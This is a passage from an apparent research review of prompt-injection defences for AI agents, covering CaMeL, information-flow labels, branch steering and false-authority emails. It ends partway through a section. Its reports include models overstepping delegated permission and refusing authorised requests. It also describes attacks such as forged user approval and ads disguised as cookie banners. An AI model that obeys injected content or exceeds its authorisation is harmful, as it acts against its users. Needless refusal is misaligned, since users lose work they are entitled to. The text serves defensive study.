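Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an attack on websites that query a database in the language SQL. Suppose a site puts whatever name a visitor enters directly into the text of a command. A visitor can enter a quotation mark, which ends the name early, followed by a command of their own, and the database will run it. Developers prevent this with *parameterised queries*, in which the site sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name. The database works out the command's structure before it fills in the placeholder, so nothing in the name can become part of the command.

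Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that the fix for SQL injection works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and role tags can't replace one because they work only through the model's learned weights. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never have a similarly complete fix.

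David C suggests treating prompt injection as a *confused deputy* problem. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Suppose a company's print service can read every file, and an employee without access to the payroll file asks the service to print it. The company can prevent this by making the service check the employee's permissions. A language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy", can't make such a check reliably because it may be wrong about whose request it is acting on.

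He advises planning for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and relying on safeguards in ordinary software. One simple rule is to reduce the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, so a model reading a stranger's email would have no more access than the stranger. If the remaining risk is too high, he says, a language model may be the wrong choice.

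### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

The main argument for software controls is that they don't depend on a model recognising an attack. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a detector that catches 99% of attacks fails by security standards, because attackers will look for the other 1%. Attackers can also keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, in which attacks on coding agents succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with a hundred. A fixed rule in software returns the same result for the same call, however many times an attacker tries it.

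The difficulty is keeping the agent useful. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between a model that plans the task and has tools but never reads untrusted text, and a second model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. This stops instructions in a document from reaching the model with the tools, but the plan still depends on facts that the second model supplies. If the plan is to send a file to Bob at the address in some meeting notes, an attacker who can edit the notes can make the second model return a different address.

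CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, tackles this weakness by tracking where every value came from. It works as follows:

1. The planner, a language model, reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program contains every tool call the task may need.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the calls.
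3. When a step requires understanding untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model. This reader returns a value in the form that the program specifies, such as an email address. The planner never sees the value.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call. The system can also ask the user to approve a call that the policy would otherwise stop.

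Others have extended this design. CaMeL finds a forbidden call only when the program reaches it, perhaps after a long and expensive run. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before it starts. If some path through the program would break a rule, such as isolating a computer from the network without approval, it sends that path to the planner, which tries to repair the plan. *SPA* (2026) keeps the labels on data that an agent stores during one request and uses in a later one.

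### Control flow, information flow and noninterference

Three terms describe what such systems try to guarantee:

- *Control-flow integrity* means that an agent makes only the tool calls in a plan based on trusted information, in the order and under the conditions that the plan sets. Untrusted data can still supply the arguments of a call, or determine which of the plan's branches runs.
- *Information-flow control* labels data, carries the labels through every computation, and stops a value from reaching a place where its label isn't acceptable. Integrity labels record whether an outsider could have influenced a value, and confidentiality labels record who may read it.
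- *Noninterference* is the property that information-flow control aims for. If two runs differ only in their secret data, an observer who isn't allowed to know the secrets sees the same thing in both. The equivalent for integrity is that changing the untrusted inputs leaves the trusted results unchanged.

Full noninterference is too strict for many agents. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's availability. Its replies depend on the user's private calendar, so it violates noninterference even though it does what the user wants.

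Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is *relatively secure* if an attacker can't use it to tell apart any two values of the private data that they couldn't tell apart using the reference agent. An injection that makes the assistant send the calendar passes this test because an ordinary meeting request would have revealed the same information, but one that makes it send a password reset code fails.

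The test limits which secrets can leak, but not how fast. Suppose an agent's normal job includes telling a stranger whether a guess at a PIN is right. For any two PINs, some guess would get a different answer for each, so an injection that reveals the whole PIN at once still counts as relatively secure. Dongol also defines a stricter version that rules this out.

Dongol used computer-checked proofs to show that a control much like David C's rule is relatively secure for any plan. As soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the software permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection produces a single call, that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys, and that the attacker can't observe timing or refused calls. The agent can't use the withdrawn tools after reading the text, even for the user's own task.

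### Paying an invoice from the inbox

Suppose a user tells a CaMeL agent to pay the plumber's invoice in the inbox and explain what it was for. The planner writes a program that finds the plumber's latest email, has the reader extract the account number, amount and description, sends the money, and shows the user the description. The policy allows payments to accounts the user has saved and requires approval for any other account.

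An attacker who can write or alter the email might try several things:

| What the attacker puts in the email | What happens |
|---|---|
| A command to forward the whole inbox to a stranger | Nothing, because the program has no forwarding step |
| The attacker's account number | The software asks the user to approve the payment |
| An inflated amount, with the plumber's saved account number | The payment goes through |
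| A false description of the work | The user reads it |

Control-flow integrity stops the forwarding command however the attacker words it. Labels are needed when the attacker changes the account number, because that payment would still go through with two separate models and no labels.

A stricter policy could also stop the inflated amount. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows a payment only if neither the recipient nor the amount derives from untrusted data. But this rule would stop every invoice, because the label records only where an amount came from, and correct amounts arrive by email just as inflated ones do.

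Asking the user helps only if the user can check the details, for example against an earlier invoice. Willison also worries that people who have to approve many actions will start approving everything. Dongol compared two kinds of approval for an agent that, unlike CaMeL, lets the model insert its own calls. If the user approves the next use of the email tool, an injected call can use up that approval to send private data. If the user approves an exact message, only that message can go out, but an attacker who can time the message may still learn whether the private data is identical to it.

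No policy applies to the false description, because the user asked to see the text. The same is true of a slanted summary. If the user had asked whether to dispute the invoice, the reader's answer could mislead them without any forbidden call, and the agent would treat the user's next instruction as fully authorized.

### Secrets that escape their labels

Even where a policy applies, it works only if the labels are right. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found two ways for secrets to escape CaMeL's tracking.

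If a program emails an outsider only when a bank balance is above a threshold, the email reveals something about the balance. CaMeL blocks the email because the condition depends on secret data. But a program can also reveal a secret by skipping a step. Suppose two public variables, *rich* and *tmp*, both start as true. If the balance is above the threshold, the program sets *tmp* to false. If *tmp* is still true, it sets *rich* to false. If *rich* is still true, it sends the email.

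When the balance is high, the program skips the line that would have changed *rich*. CaMeL labels a variable secret only on the branch that runs, so *rich* stays public even though its value now reveals the balance, and the email goes out. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s.

The second leak is in CaMeL's retry loop, the code that reruns a failed program. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so the outcome can reveal one bit of it. Because the loop is outside the part of the system that tracks labels, an attacker may be able to repeat this and extract the whole secret bit by bit.

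Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, the *LLMbda calculus*, to rule out such leaks. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. If a condition that depends on a secret would change a public conversation, the program stops. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent is running, and checked the proof by computer.

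Because models choose words at random and some programs never finish, the theorem is about probabilities. Take two runs whose inputs differ only in data that the observer may not see, and let d₁ and d₂ be their probabilities of not finishing. Then

distance between the visible results ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all visible results. If both runs always finish, the distance is zero and the observer learns nothing. This holds even if an attacker controls everything the model writes, but it requires developers to label data sources correctly and put checks in the tools that need them.

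The language makes one deliberate exception, which lets a program *endorse* an untrusted value by relabelling it as trusted. For example, an agent might read a customer's email, choose one of eight fixed categories, and use the category as the subject of its reply. An attacker can influence which category it chooses, but this gives them at most three bits of control and no way to insert their own text. If the endorsed value is an account number, they have much more control. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsement can't expose secrets, but the guarantee about trusted results no longer holds for endorsed values.

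### The cost in completed tasks

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in their language and compared it with CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in the data agents read. The banking part has 16 tasks with nine attacks on each, and they ran every combination three times. They also ran CaMeL without its policies, which removes the checks on tool calls but keeps the planner and reader separate. Some CaMeL runs didn't finish, so its totals are smaller.

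| System | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75% | 65% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 65% | 60% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 71% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 72% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 38% | 30% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 38% | 42% | 0 of 357 |

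Switching on CaMeL's policies roughly halved the number of tasks it completed, because many tasks require the agent to act on information from a file or a message. The policies had few attacks left to stop on this benchmark, since only five of 622 succeeded with the policies off. In about two thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the task, so separating the planner from the reader is usually enough to stop it. In the other third, the plan could have carried out the attack, but most of these attacks failed too.

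The policies may still be necessary, because AgentDojo's attacks are a fixed set, and an attacker who knew the system could focus on the values the reader returns. The numbers of completed tasks are also rough. With only 16 tasks, most of the figures without attacks have margins of error of about 20 percentage points or more, which is large enough to account for the differences between Randori and CaMeL without policies.

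These results look worse for CaMeL than earlier ones did. Narisetty and colleagues report that in its original evaluation, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks and an undefended agent completed 84%, with CaMeL using almost three times as many tokens. That evaluation used a different model and covered more than banking. But Garby and colleagues cite a similar loss in another system with strict policies, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 workplace messaging tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on.

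Randori avoids most of the loss by endorsing data. Before the agent reads any untrusted values, the planner decides which of them the program may use, so text in a document can't cause the document's data to be endorsed. Without endorsement, the share of tasks that Randori completed with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 65% to 54%. That difference is within the margin of error, but the reason for it is clear, since three of the tasks require a payment or similar action based on a file.

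### The semantic limit

Both successful attacks on Randori were on the same task, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a text file. The attacker replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, and the agent followed the altered file, as the user had asked. To refuse, the agent would have had to judge that the request looked suspicious, and labels can't be used to make that judgment. Information-flow control could prevent this attack only by forbidding all payments based on files.

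Garby and colleagues call this the *semantic limit* of information-flow defences and argue that four independently built systems have run into it, but the failures are less uniform than that suggests. CaMeL's original evaluation had the same problem with payment files. CaMeL's other failure, and Tacit's only one, came from quoting a hotel review word for word, which the benchmark counts as a successful attack. A fourth system, FIDES, also excludes that case. The review is closer to the false description of the plumber's work, because the agent passes on an outsider's words and the harm depends on whether the user believes them. Labels can't establish whether the text is true in either case. Some critics go further and argue that whether information should flow at all depends on its context, which a fixed policy can't capture.

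### Masking untrusted parts of a web page

CaMeL's planner can write its program without seeing any data because each tool's function is known in advance. A web agent usually has to see a page before it can choose what to click, and the page may mix the site's own menus with comments from strangers. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) replaces each untrusted part with a placeholder such as "user comment" before the agent sees the page. If the agent needs information about a comment, it queries a quarantined model, which can answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list.

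They tested this on ten websites of their own, with 100 tasks. With masking, three models completed about as many tasks as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On a copy of GitLab, a site for software projects, the models completed slightly fewer tasks with masking, but made up the difference when the quarantined model could also return text that the user had approved.

When Nikolić and colleagues planted strengthened attacks from WASP, a benchmark for web agents, none succeeded. This result mainly shows that the software works as designed. The agent never receives the attacker's text, so better wording wouldn't help the attacker. The guarantee covers the agent's control flow, and it holds only if the site's owner is honest and every untrusted element is labelled correctly. The researchers labelled three real sites by hand, using 15 to 30 rules for each. They also had a language model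 infer the labels from page structure. Its labels mostly matched those chosen by people, but a single missed comment box could let an attack in.

The answers can still be false. If the agent asks whether most reviews of a product are positive, a malicious review may cause the quarantined model to answer yes, and the agent may buy the product.

### Branch steering

A false yes or no can do more damage when a plan has many branches. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for whatever might appear. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

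These agents have control-flow integrity, since nothing on the screen can add a step to the plan. But an attacker can change which steps run, which Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. For example, a typical plan includes a step for closing a cookie banner if there is one. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie banner. The quarantined model then classifies the advertisement as a banner and outputs its position. Following the planned step, the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site.

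Policies on tool calls don't help much here. A policy can check an email's recipient, but it can't determine from a click's coordinates whether the click will close a banner, delete a file or open a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues therefore tried checking the quarantined model's answers against the page's underlying code, or against a second model. Both checks work only some of the time, and the researchers designed an attack to expose the weakness of each.

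Branch steering can also affect agents that use ordinary tools. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and precisely follow the instructions in it. In two runs with CaMeL's policies off, the planner wrote a program with a branch for every available tool, and the file's contents determined which branches ran. Control-flow integrity guaranteed very little in these runs because the plan already allowed calls to every tool.

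Steering can leak secrets too. Dongol analysed a plan that sends an outsider either a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer to a question. Both numbers are public constants, so they pass a check on their labels. But if an injection makes the answer depend on the user's private notes, the number sent reveals something about them. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to close this channel by also labelling values according to the conditions that led to them, but Dongol's proofs don't cover that mode.

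### Guarantees that end at a boundary

A guarantee about one agent may not hold for a group. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL without policies. One coordinated the others, one read a database of job applicants, and one sent messages. The user wanted a summary of the applicants sent to a colleague. An attacker had put an instruction in the database, and both the database agent and the coordinator correctly treated it as data. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

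The researchers fixed this by sending untrusted values between agents separately from instructions, with their labels attached. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran it separately, and 0.0% with the fix. At 0.2%, such failures were rare on that set of attacks, but an attacker who knows how the agents are connected can try to cause them.

Labels can also be wrong from the start. Most of these systems label whatever the user types as trusted, so a stranger's text gets the user's authority when the user pastes it in. Long-term memory causes the same problem if the software treats stored notes as trusted after a web page has influenced them. In Dongol's model of a reported ChatGPT attack that worked this way, treating the memory as untrusted stopped the leak.

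Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested these controls mostly against attacks chosen in advance, the same way they tested detectors that later failed against adaptive attackers. They ran a small test of Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls with rules that a language model writes. With Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get past Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one handwritten attack on a weak model. A proof like the one for LLMbda covers every attack within its assumptions, so tests like this are most useful for checking the assumptions themselves, such as that labels are correct and policies are sensible.

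## Can content mislead an agent without giving it an instruction?

Content can mislead an agent by giving it false information instead of an instruction. An attacker can inflate the amount on an invoice, send an email falsely stating that a manager has approved a payment, or report a nonexistent fault on a web page. Such statements can change what an agent does even when it has correctly identified the user's instructions and follows no others. They are hard to filter out because true statements of the same kind are often what the agent was looking for.

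### An email about a travel refund

Suppose an employee emails a company's AI assistant to ask for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) uses a case like this to argue against treating prompt injection as instructions hidden in data. Handling refund requests is the assistant's job, so the request itself is no sign of an attack. Its legitimacy depends on whether the head of department really approved the refund. An assistant that ignored all such claims would be safe from false ones but would also ignore genuine approvals.

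They turn instead to *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that whether someone may pass on information depends on the norms of the setting. A laboratory may send a patient's test results to the patient's doctor, for example, but the doctor may not send them to the patient's employer. The theory describes each norm with five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply to anything an agent does on request:

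| Parameter | Question | In the refund email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who is asking? | The employee |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The employee |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The company's |
| Information type | What information or action is involved? | A payment |
| Transmission principle | What makes it permissible? | The head of department's approval |

If the employee is lying, only the last entry is false, and the assistant would be right to pay if that entry were true. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think many attacks work by supplying a false value for one of these parameters. A fake system tag misrepresents the sender, and so does a phishing email whose domain matches its link. In branch steering, an advertisement is disguised as a cookie banner, which misrepresents the kind of action a click will perform.

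Not every lie an agent reads is a prompt injection, though. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines an injection as content meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. Suppose a user asks an agent to settle a dispute and to take the refund amount from the order record, which lists $899.99. A buyer who submits evidence claiming a refund of $1,074.99 is attempting an injection, because the buyer has no authority over the amount. If the user had only asked why the buyer wanted a refund, a lie about damage would be ordinary misinformation, because the buyer is the right source for that answer. By this definition, the refund email is an injection, because employees can't approve their own refunds.

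### One clause in 4,200 pairs of emails

To test how agents handle false claims of authority, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write 4,200 pairs of business emails. The two emails in each pair differ in one clause. In one pair, a colleague sends a draft contract. One version claims that company rules have already authorised the recipient's assistant to send acknowledgements, while the neutral version says an automated reply would be fine.

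The agent had a tool for sending email. The user asked it either to summarise the emails, in which case it should send nothing, or to reply to them as well. The researchers tested Llama-3.3-70B and SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama with further training to resist prompt injection. The table shows how often each model sent an email, in percent:

| User's request | Email | Llama-3.3-70B | SecAlign-70B |
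|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise only | Neutral | 49.8 | 85.1 |
| Summarise only | Claims authority | 54.0 | 88.2 |
| Summarise and reply | Neutral | 97.3 | 99.7 |
| Summarise and reply | Claims authority | 97.7 | 99.8 |

The false claim made little difference. When the user had asked only for a summary, it raised Llama's reply rate by 4.2 percentage points and SecAlign's by 3.1. If the claim were the main cause of the replies, they should have been far less common without it. More likely, the models handled delegation poorly and didn't treat a request for a summary as a limit on what they could do. The user's permission raised Llama's rate by more than 40 points, but SecAlign's by only 12 to 15.

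Two features of the test probably raised all the rates. The neutral emails also mention the assistant, often to invite a reply from it, so they don't show what the models would do without an invitation. The system prompt told the agent to send emails when appropriate without asking the user first. Llama-3.3 is an old model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an email in under 1% of cases that contained the same kind of false claim.

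False claims may matter more in other settings. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one AI agent tried to get another's approval. In one environment, the second agent approved 48% of the time when the first had made a false claim and 16% when it hadn't. In another environment, the figures were 48% and 44%. These are correlations, so the false claims may not have caused these differences.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested two of Meta's prompt injection classifiers on the emails. The classifiers distinguished the two versions with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. They saw only the email, which contains neither the user's request nor any evidence that the authorisation exists, so a careful person would have struggled too. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, spotting a well-developed attack of this kind is as hard as detecting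 a lie, often without the necessary context.

Training a model to disregard outside text, as SecAlign was, may also make it less likely to warn the user about that text. The researchers asked Llama and SecAlign to summarise emails containing about 4,300 injections written by people, and to flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%.

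### Approval that seems to come from the user

Claude Sonnet 4.6's resistance didn't last when the attacker could adapt. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a second copy of Claude rewrite the emails in response to feedback. The second copy had three attempts of up to 15 rounds for each of 150 scenarios. In 96.7% of the scenarios, the target eventually sent an email that the user hadn't authorised. Without further changes, the best emails also succeeded 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

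The most common successful strategy was to make the false permission appear to come from the user rather than from the email's sender. In one scenario, Claude attributed the claim of permission in the original email to the sender in its written reasoning and flagged an injection. After the email was rewritten, Claude wrote that the user had "explicitly stated" the permission.

These results are behavioural and don't by themselves show how the model's activations represent the forged permission. The model might represent it as the user's own words, as a true claim made by the sender, or as a doubtful claim that it acts on anyway. In all three cases it would send the email, and its written reasoning is an imperfect guide to which one occurred. A study of false approvals could use probes for a claim's source and its truth, like the role probes in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, then change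 those representations to see whether the agent's decision changes.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tried attacks that used persuasion without inventing permission, such as warning that a delayed reply would cause harm. These rarely worked on Claude but succeeded in 79.0% of scenarios with GPT-5.2. However, the attacking model often invented permission despite the rule against it, so the researchers treat this result as qualitative.

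### Statements and commands

A false statement may work better than a command against defences that look for commands. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three web pages that Claude Sonnet 4.6 read while working as an assistant to software engineers. Two pages told the agent to update a record. Claude checked them against other sources and refused both times, although it repeated one false value in its warning. The third page only stated, falsely, that two technical identifiers didn't match. Claude reported the mismatch to a vice president as a serious problem without checking it against other sources. Wei and colleagues conclude that declarative wording bypasses the defences that imperative wording triggers in the model.

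This conclusion rests on three cases and one model. The pages looked alike but made different false claims, and the third claim also suited the agent's task better. An incident report is supposed to list mismatches, so reporting one was part of the job, whereas changing a record was an additional action. From these cases, we can't separate the effect of grammar from the effect of fitting the task.

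Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 90 cases and 1,343 attacks. Within each case, they kept the harmful outcome the same and varied which of the agent's beliefs the attack targeted. In the dispute over the refund, every attack aimed at the same inflated payment. The table shows the average attack success rate across five models, in percent, with no defence and with a defence that uses a language model to find and remove injections:

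| Target of the attack | Example from the refund dispute | No defence | Detect and remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which refund to issue | 15.0 | 2.4 |
| Decision rule | An invented policy on repair costs | 21.2 | 5.4 |
| Consequences | A false warning about a smaller refund | 13.7 | 2.7 |
| Available actions | A false limit on what the system can process | 19.0 | 3.9 |
| Meaning of a record | A false account of what the listed price includes | 12.4 | 9.5 |
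| Current facts | A false authorised total | 18.6 | 12.1 |

The defence worked well against attacks on the agent's goal, which most resemble ordinary injected commands, but poorly against false facts and false readings of a record. On two of the models, it completely removed 78–85% of the attacks on the goal but only 26–34% of those that used false facts or readings. The gap remained after the researchers rewrote the attacks to make them harder to detect. These results support the broader point that a defence built to find commands can miss false information. They don't directly confirm the claim about grammar, because Zhang and colleagues sorted attacks by target, and an imperative sentence can also misstate what a record means.

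Restricting the agent's tool calls with Progent reduced the attack success rate only slightly, from 17.0% to 15.4%. Progent allowed the call because the agent was supposed to issue a refund, and only the amount was wrong. CaMeL, set up to accept amounts and recipients only from trusted fields, reduced the rate to 1.3%. However, agents using CaMeL completed only 13.3% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 95.3% for undefended agents.

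Attackers can also make an agent mistake data they control for data it should trust, such as the name of a comment's author. Most defences that separate instructions from data do not reliably stop this, according to *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

### Permission that spreads too far

An agent can also overstep its permission when nobody has lied to it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 conversations in which a user lets the agent handle one kind of request from a colleague, and the colleague later asks for something else. For example, a finance director lets the agent pull standard reports for a colleague, who then asks it to approve an expense. The agent should check with the director first. The table shows how often each model carried out the request anyway, in percent:

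| Model | No earlier requests | After 1 to 10 permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2 | 24.5 |

The models still carried out more than 90% of permitted requests, so the history hadn't simply made them less willing to act. The earlier requests apparently helped them infer how far the permission went. Some of the "violations" are debatable. In one conversation, the user lets the agent "make or update tasks" for a colleague, and the test counts raising a task's priority as a violation, although many people would call that an update.

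More context doesn't always help an agent resist attacks. When Wei and colleagues lengthened the conversations in eight financial cases from 10 turns to 64, the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 50.0% to 77.5%. Those extra turns were general work, whereas the ones in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test were examples of what the user allowed. An attacker who can influence early exchanges might also use them to make a later request seem normal.

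In another test, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian put two requests in one message. A paralegal asks the assistant of a company's chief lawyer to update the status of a case, which the lawyer allows. The paralegal also asks the assistant to tell an outside law firm that a contract's terms are acceptable, which the lawyer hasn't authorised. Across 100 such scenarios, GPT-5.2 wrote to the outside contact 65% of the time, GPT-5.4 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 6%. When the user had said that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

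The researchers describe this as authorisation leaking from one request into the other. That is plausible, but they didn't test the unauthorised request alone, so the models might have carried it out even without the permitted one beside it. The large effect of one explicit sentence suggests that much of the problem was an unstated limit. It may therefore help users to state what an agent may not do as well as what it may.

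### The impossibility argument

The title of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paper comes from an informal argument that no policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate actions. For the refund email, it goes like this:

1. Whether the assistant should pay depends on a fact that it can't check, namely whether the head of department approved the refund.
2. A dishonest employee can send exactly the email that an honest one would send.
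3. The assistant can act only on what it observes, so it is equally likely to pay in both cases.
4. Therefore, anything that makes it less likely to pay a false claim makes it equally less likely to pay a genuine one.

An appendix to the paper presents this as a short proof. Let p be the probability that the assistant pays when it sees the email. It wrongly pays the dishonest employee with probability p and wrongly refuses the honest one with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. Further training can change p, but it can't reduce the sum.

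The proof is sound, but the sum doesn't reflect how common or harmful each error is. Suppose 1,000 employees claim approval and ten are lying. An assistant that always pays makes ten mistakes, and one that always refuses makes 990. A company might accept ten wrongly paid train fares but not ten wrongly paid million-dollar invoices.

Most of the uncertainty is in the first two premises. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they haven't shown that such indistinguishable cases arise in every deployment. They also acknowledge that a trusted check can remove the ambiguity. If the head of department has to record approvals in a system that employees can't edit, the assistant can look there to tell the false claim from a true one. This is less convenient for the company, because an approval given in conversation doesn't count until someone records it. A cryptographic signature on the email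 would help less, because it would prove who sent the email but not that its claim was true. The assistant could also ask the head of department, but that takes the head's time and works only if they check before agreeing.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that an attacker can invent endless contexts, while each method of checking covers only some. This objection is stronger for open-ended work than for refunds, where a company can list the few facts that must be true before it pays. In one of their examples, an email says an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave unless the assistant confirms a meeting. They use it to show that an attacker can manipulate an agent's judgement even when the agent has correctly identified all five parameters. But the warning is also a factual claim, and few companies keep a record that would settle it.

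Checking a claim against other records helps only if the attacker can't change those records. While building their benchmark, Wei and colleagues tried to get Claude to accept a false bank routing number from an email. Claude compared it with five other sources, all of which contradicted the email, and flagged possible fraud. In a later version, the researchers planted the false number in the email and four other sources, and the agent accepted it. A real attacker would need access to all of those places.

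### Agents that can check

In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when models do get reliable information about authority. They first examined the code of OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, and three related systems. None of the four gives the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what the user may do, so the agent can't check the user's authority.

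The benchmark has 135 pairs of scenarios. The scenarios in each pair share the same request and differ only in one fact about authority, such as whether a verified colleague or an unverified outsider wrote a document. The model should act in one but not the other, and it passes the pair only if it gets both right.

Without that fact, the model receives identical input in both cases, as in the impossibility argument. If it acts with probability p and its two decisions are independent, it passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), so it can pass at most 25% of pairs on average. The ten models passed 5.8% of pairs, carried out both requests in 55%, and carried out neither in 34%.

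When given verified document labels and a list of the user's permissions, the models passed 49%. They refused 86% of unauthorised requests, up from 40%, but still failed to carry out 37% of authorised ones. In 22% of a sample of 500 such failures, the model refused, saying the data was sensitive, without mentioning who had permission to use it. Some other failures came from the test's five-turn limit. Even if software blocked every unauthorised call, the pass rate would reach only 63%, because software can't make a model carry out a request it has declined.

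Verification therefore removes the logical obstacle, but agents still make many ordinary errors. In Zhang and colleagues' results, too, attacks on undefended agents succeeded 17% of the time, even though the user's request or a record available to the agent settled the disputed decision in every case.

### How false context deceives people

People also act on false context, but Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan (2026) argue in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an *IEEE Spectrum* essay, that language models are far more gullible. They consider a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. A worker would refuse, because people draw on what they see and hear, who is asking, and what is normal in their role. People also tend to stop and reconsider when something feels wrong, and a worker who is unsure can ask the boss. Schneier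 and Raghavan argue that language models flatten all of this context into text and are overconfident.

But they also describe a scammer who called fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s pretending to be a police officer. Over long calls, he persuaded managers to strip-search employees. A manager who relied on the call alone was in much the same position as the assistant reading the refund email but, unlike the assistant, could have hung up and called the police station. Part of people's advantage may therefore come from having more ways to check a claim, rather than from judging the claim itself better.

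Schneier and Raghavan offer examples rather than a measured comparison of people and models on the same task. Some of the difference they describe depends on how developers set up the agent. They say that a model will "just make the call" where a worker would ask, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's system prompt discouraged the agent from asking. For the drive-through, Schneier and Raghavan recommend an agent that handles only food orders and refers everything else to a manager. That agent would be less capable and would still depend on the manager's judgement, and the telephone scammer deceived managers.

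## Can defenders read or repair the representations?

A filter that checks only an email can't determine whether the user wanted the actions requested in it. The model's activations contain some information about both the email and the user's request, and a company that runs the model can inspect them before the model calls a tool. Researchers have built several detectors that use these activations, but the detectors measure different things and often perform worse when the documents or the prompt format change. Other researchers have tried to repair the model so that it keeps instructions and data separate.

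### Present, recognised or obeyed

An injection is *present* if the attacker's command is in the prompt. The model *recognises* it if its activations or written reasoning represent the command as suspicious, and *obeys* it if it carries the command out. Presence is the easiest to label, because the researcher planted the injection, but it is weak evidence of harm. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) hid a traceable string in injections and followed it through 950 runs of agents built on five leading models. Every model took in the injection in every run, and differences in safety arose only afterwards.

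A model may also recognise an injection and obey it anyway, or fail to recognise one and carry on with the user's task. So a detector of whether the model recognises an injection can be poor at detecting whether the model obeys it, and vice versa.

### Five internal signals

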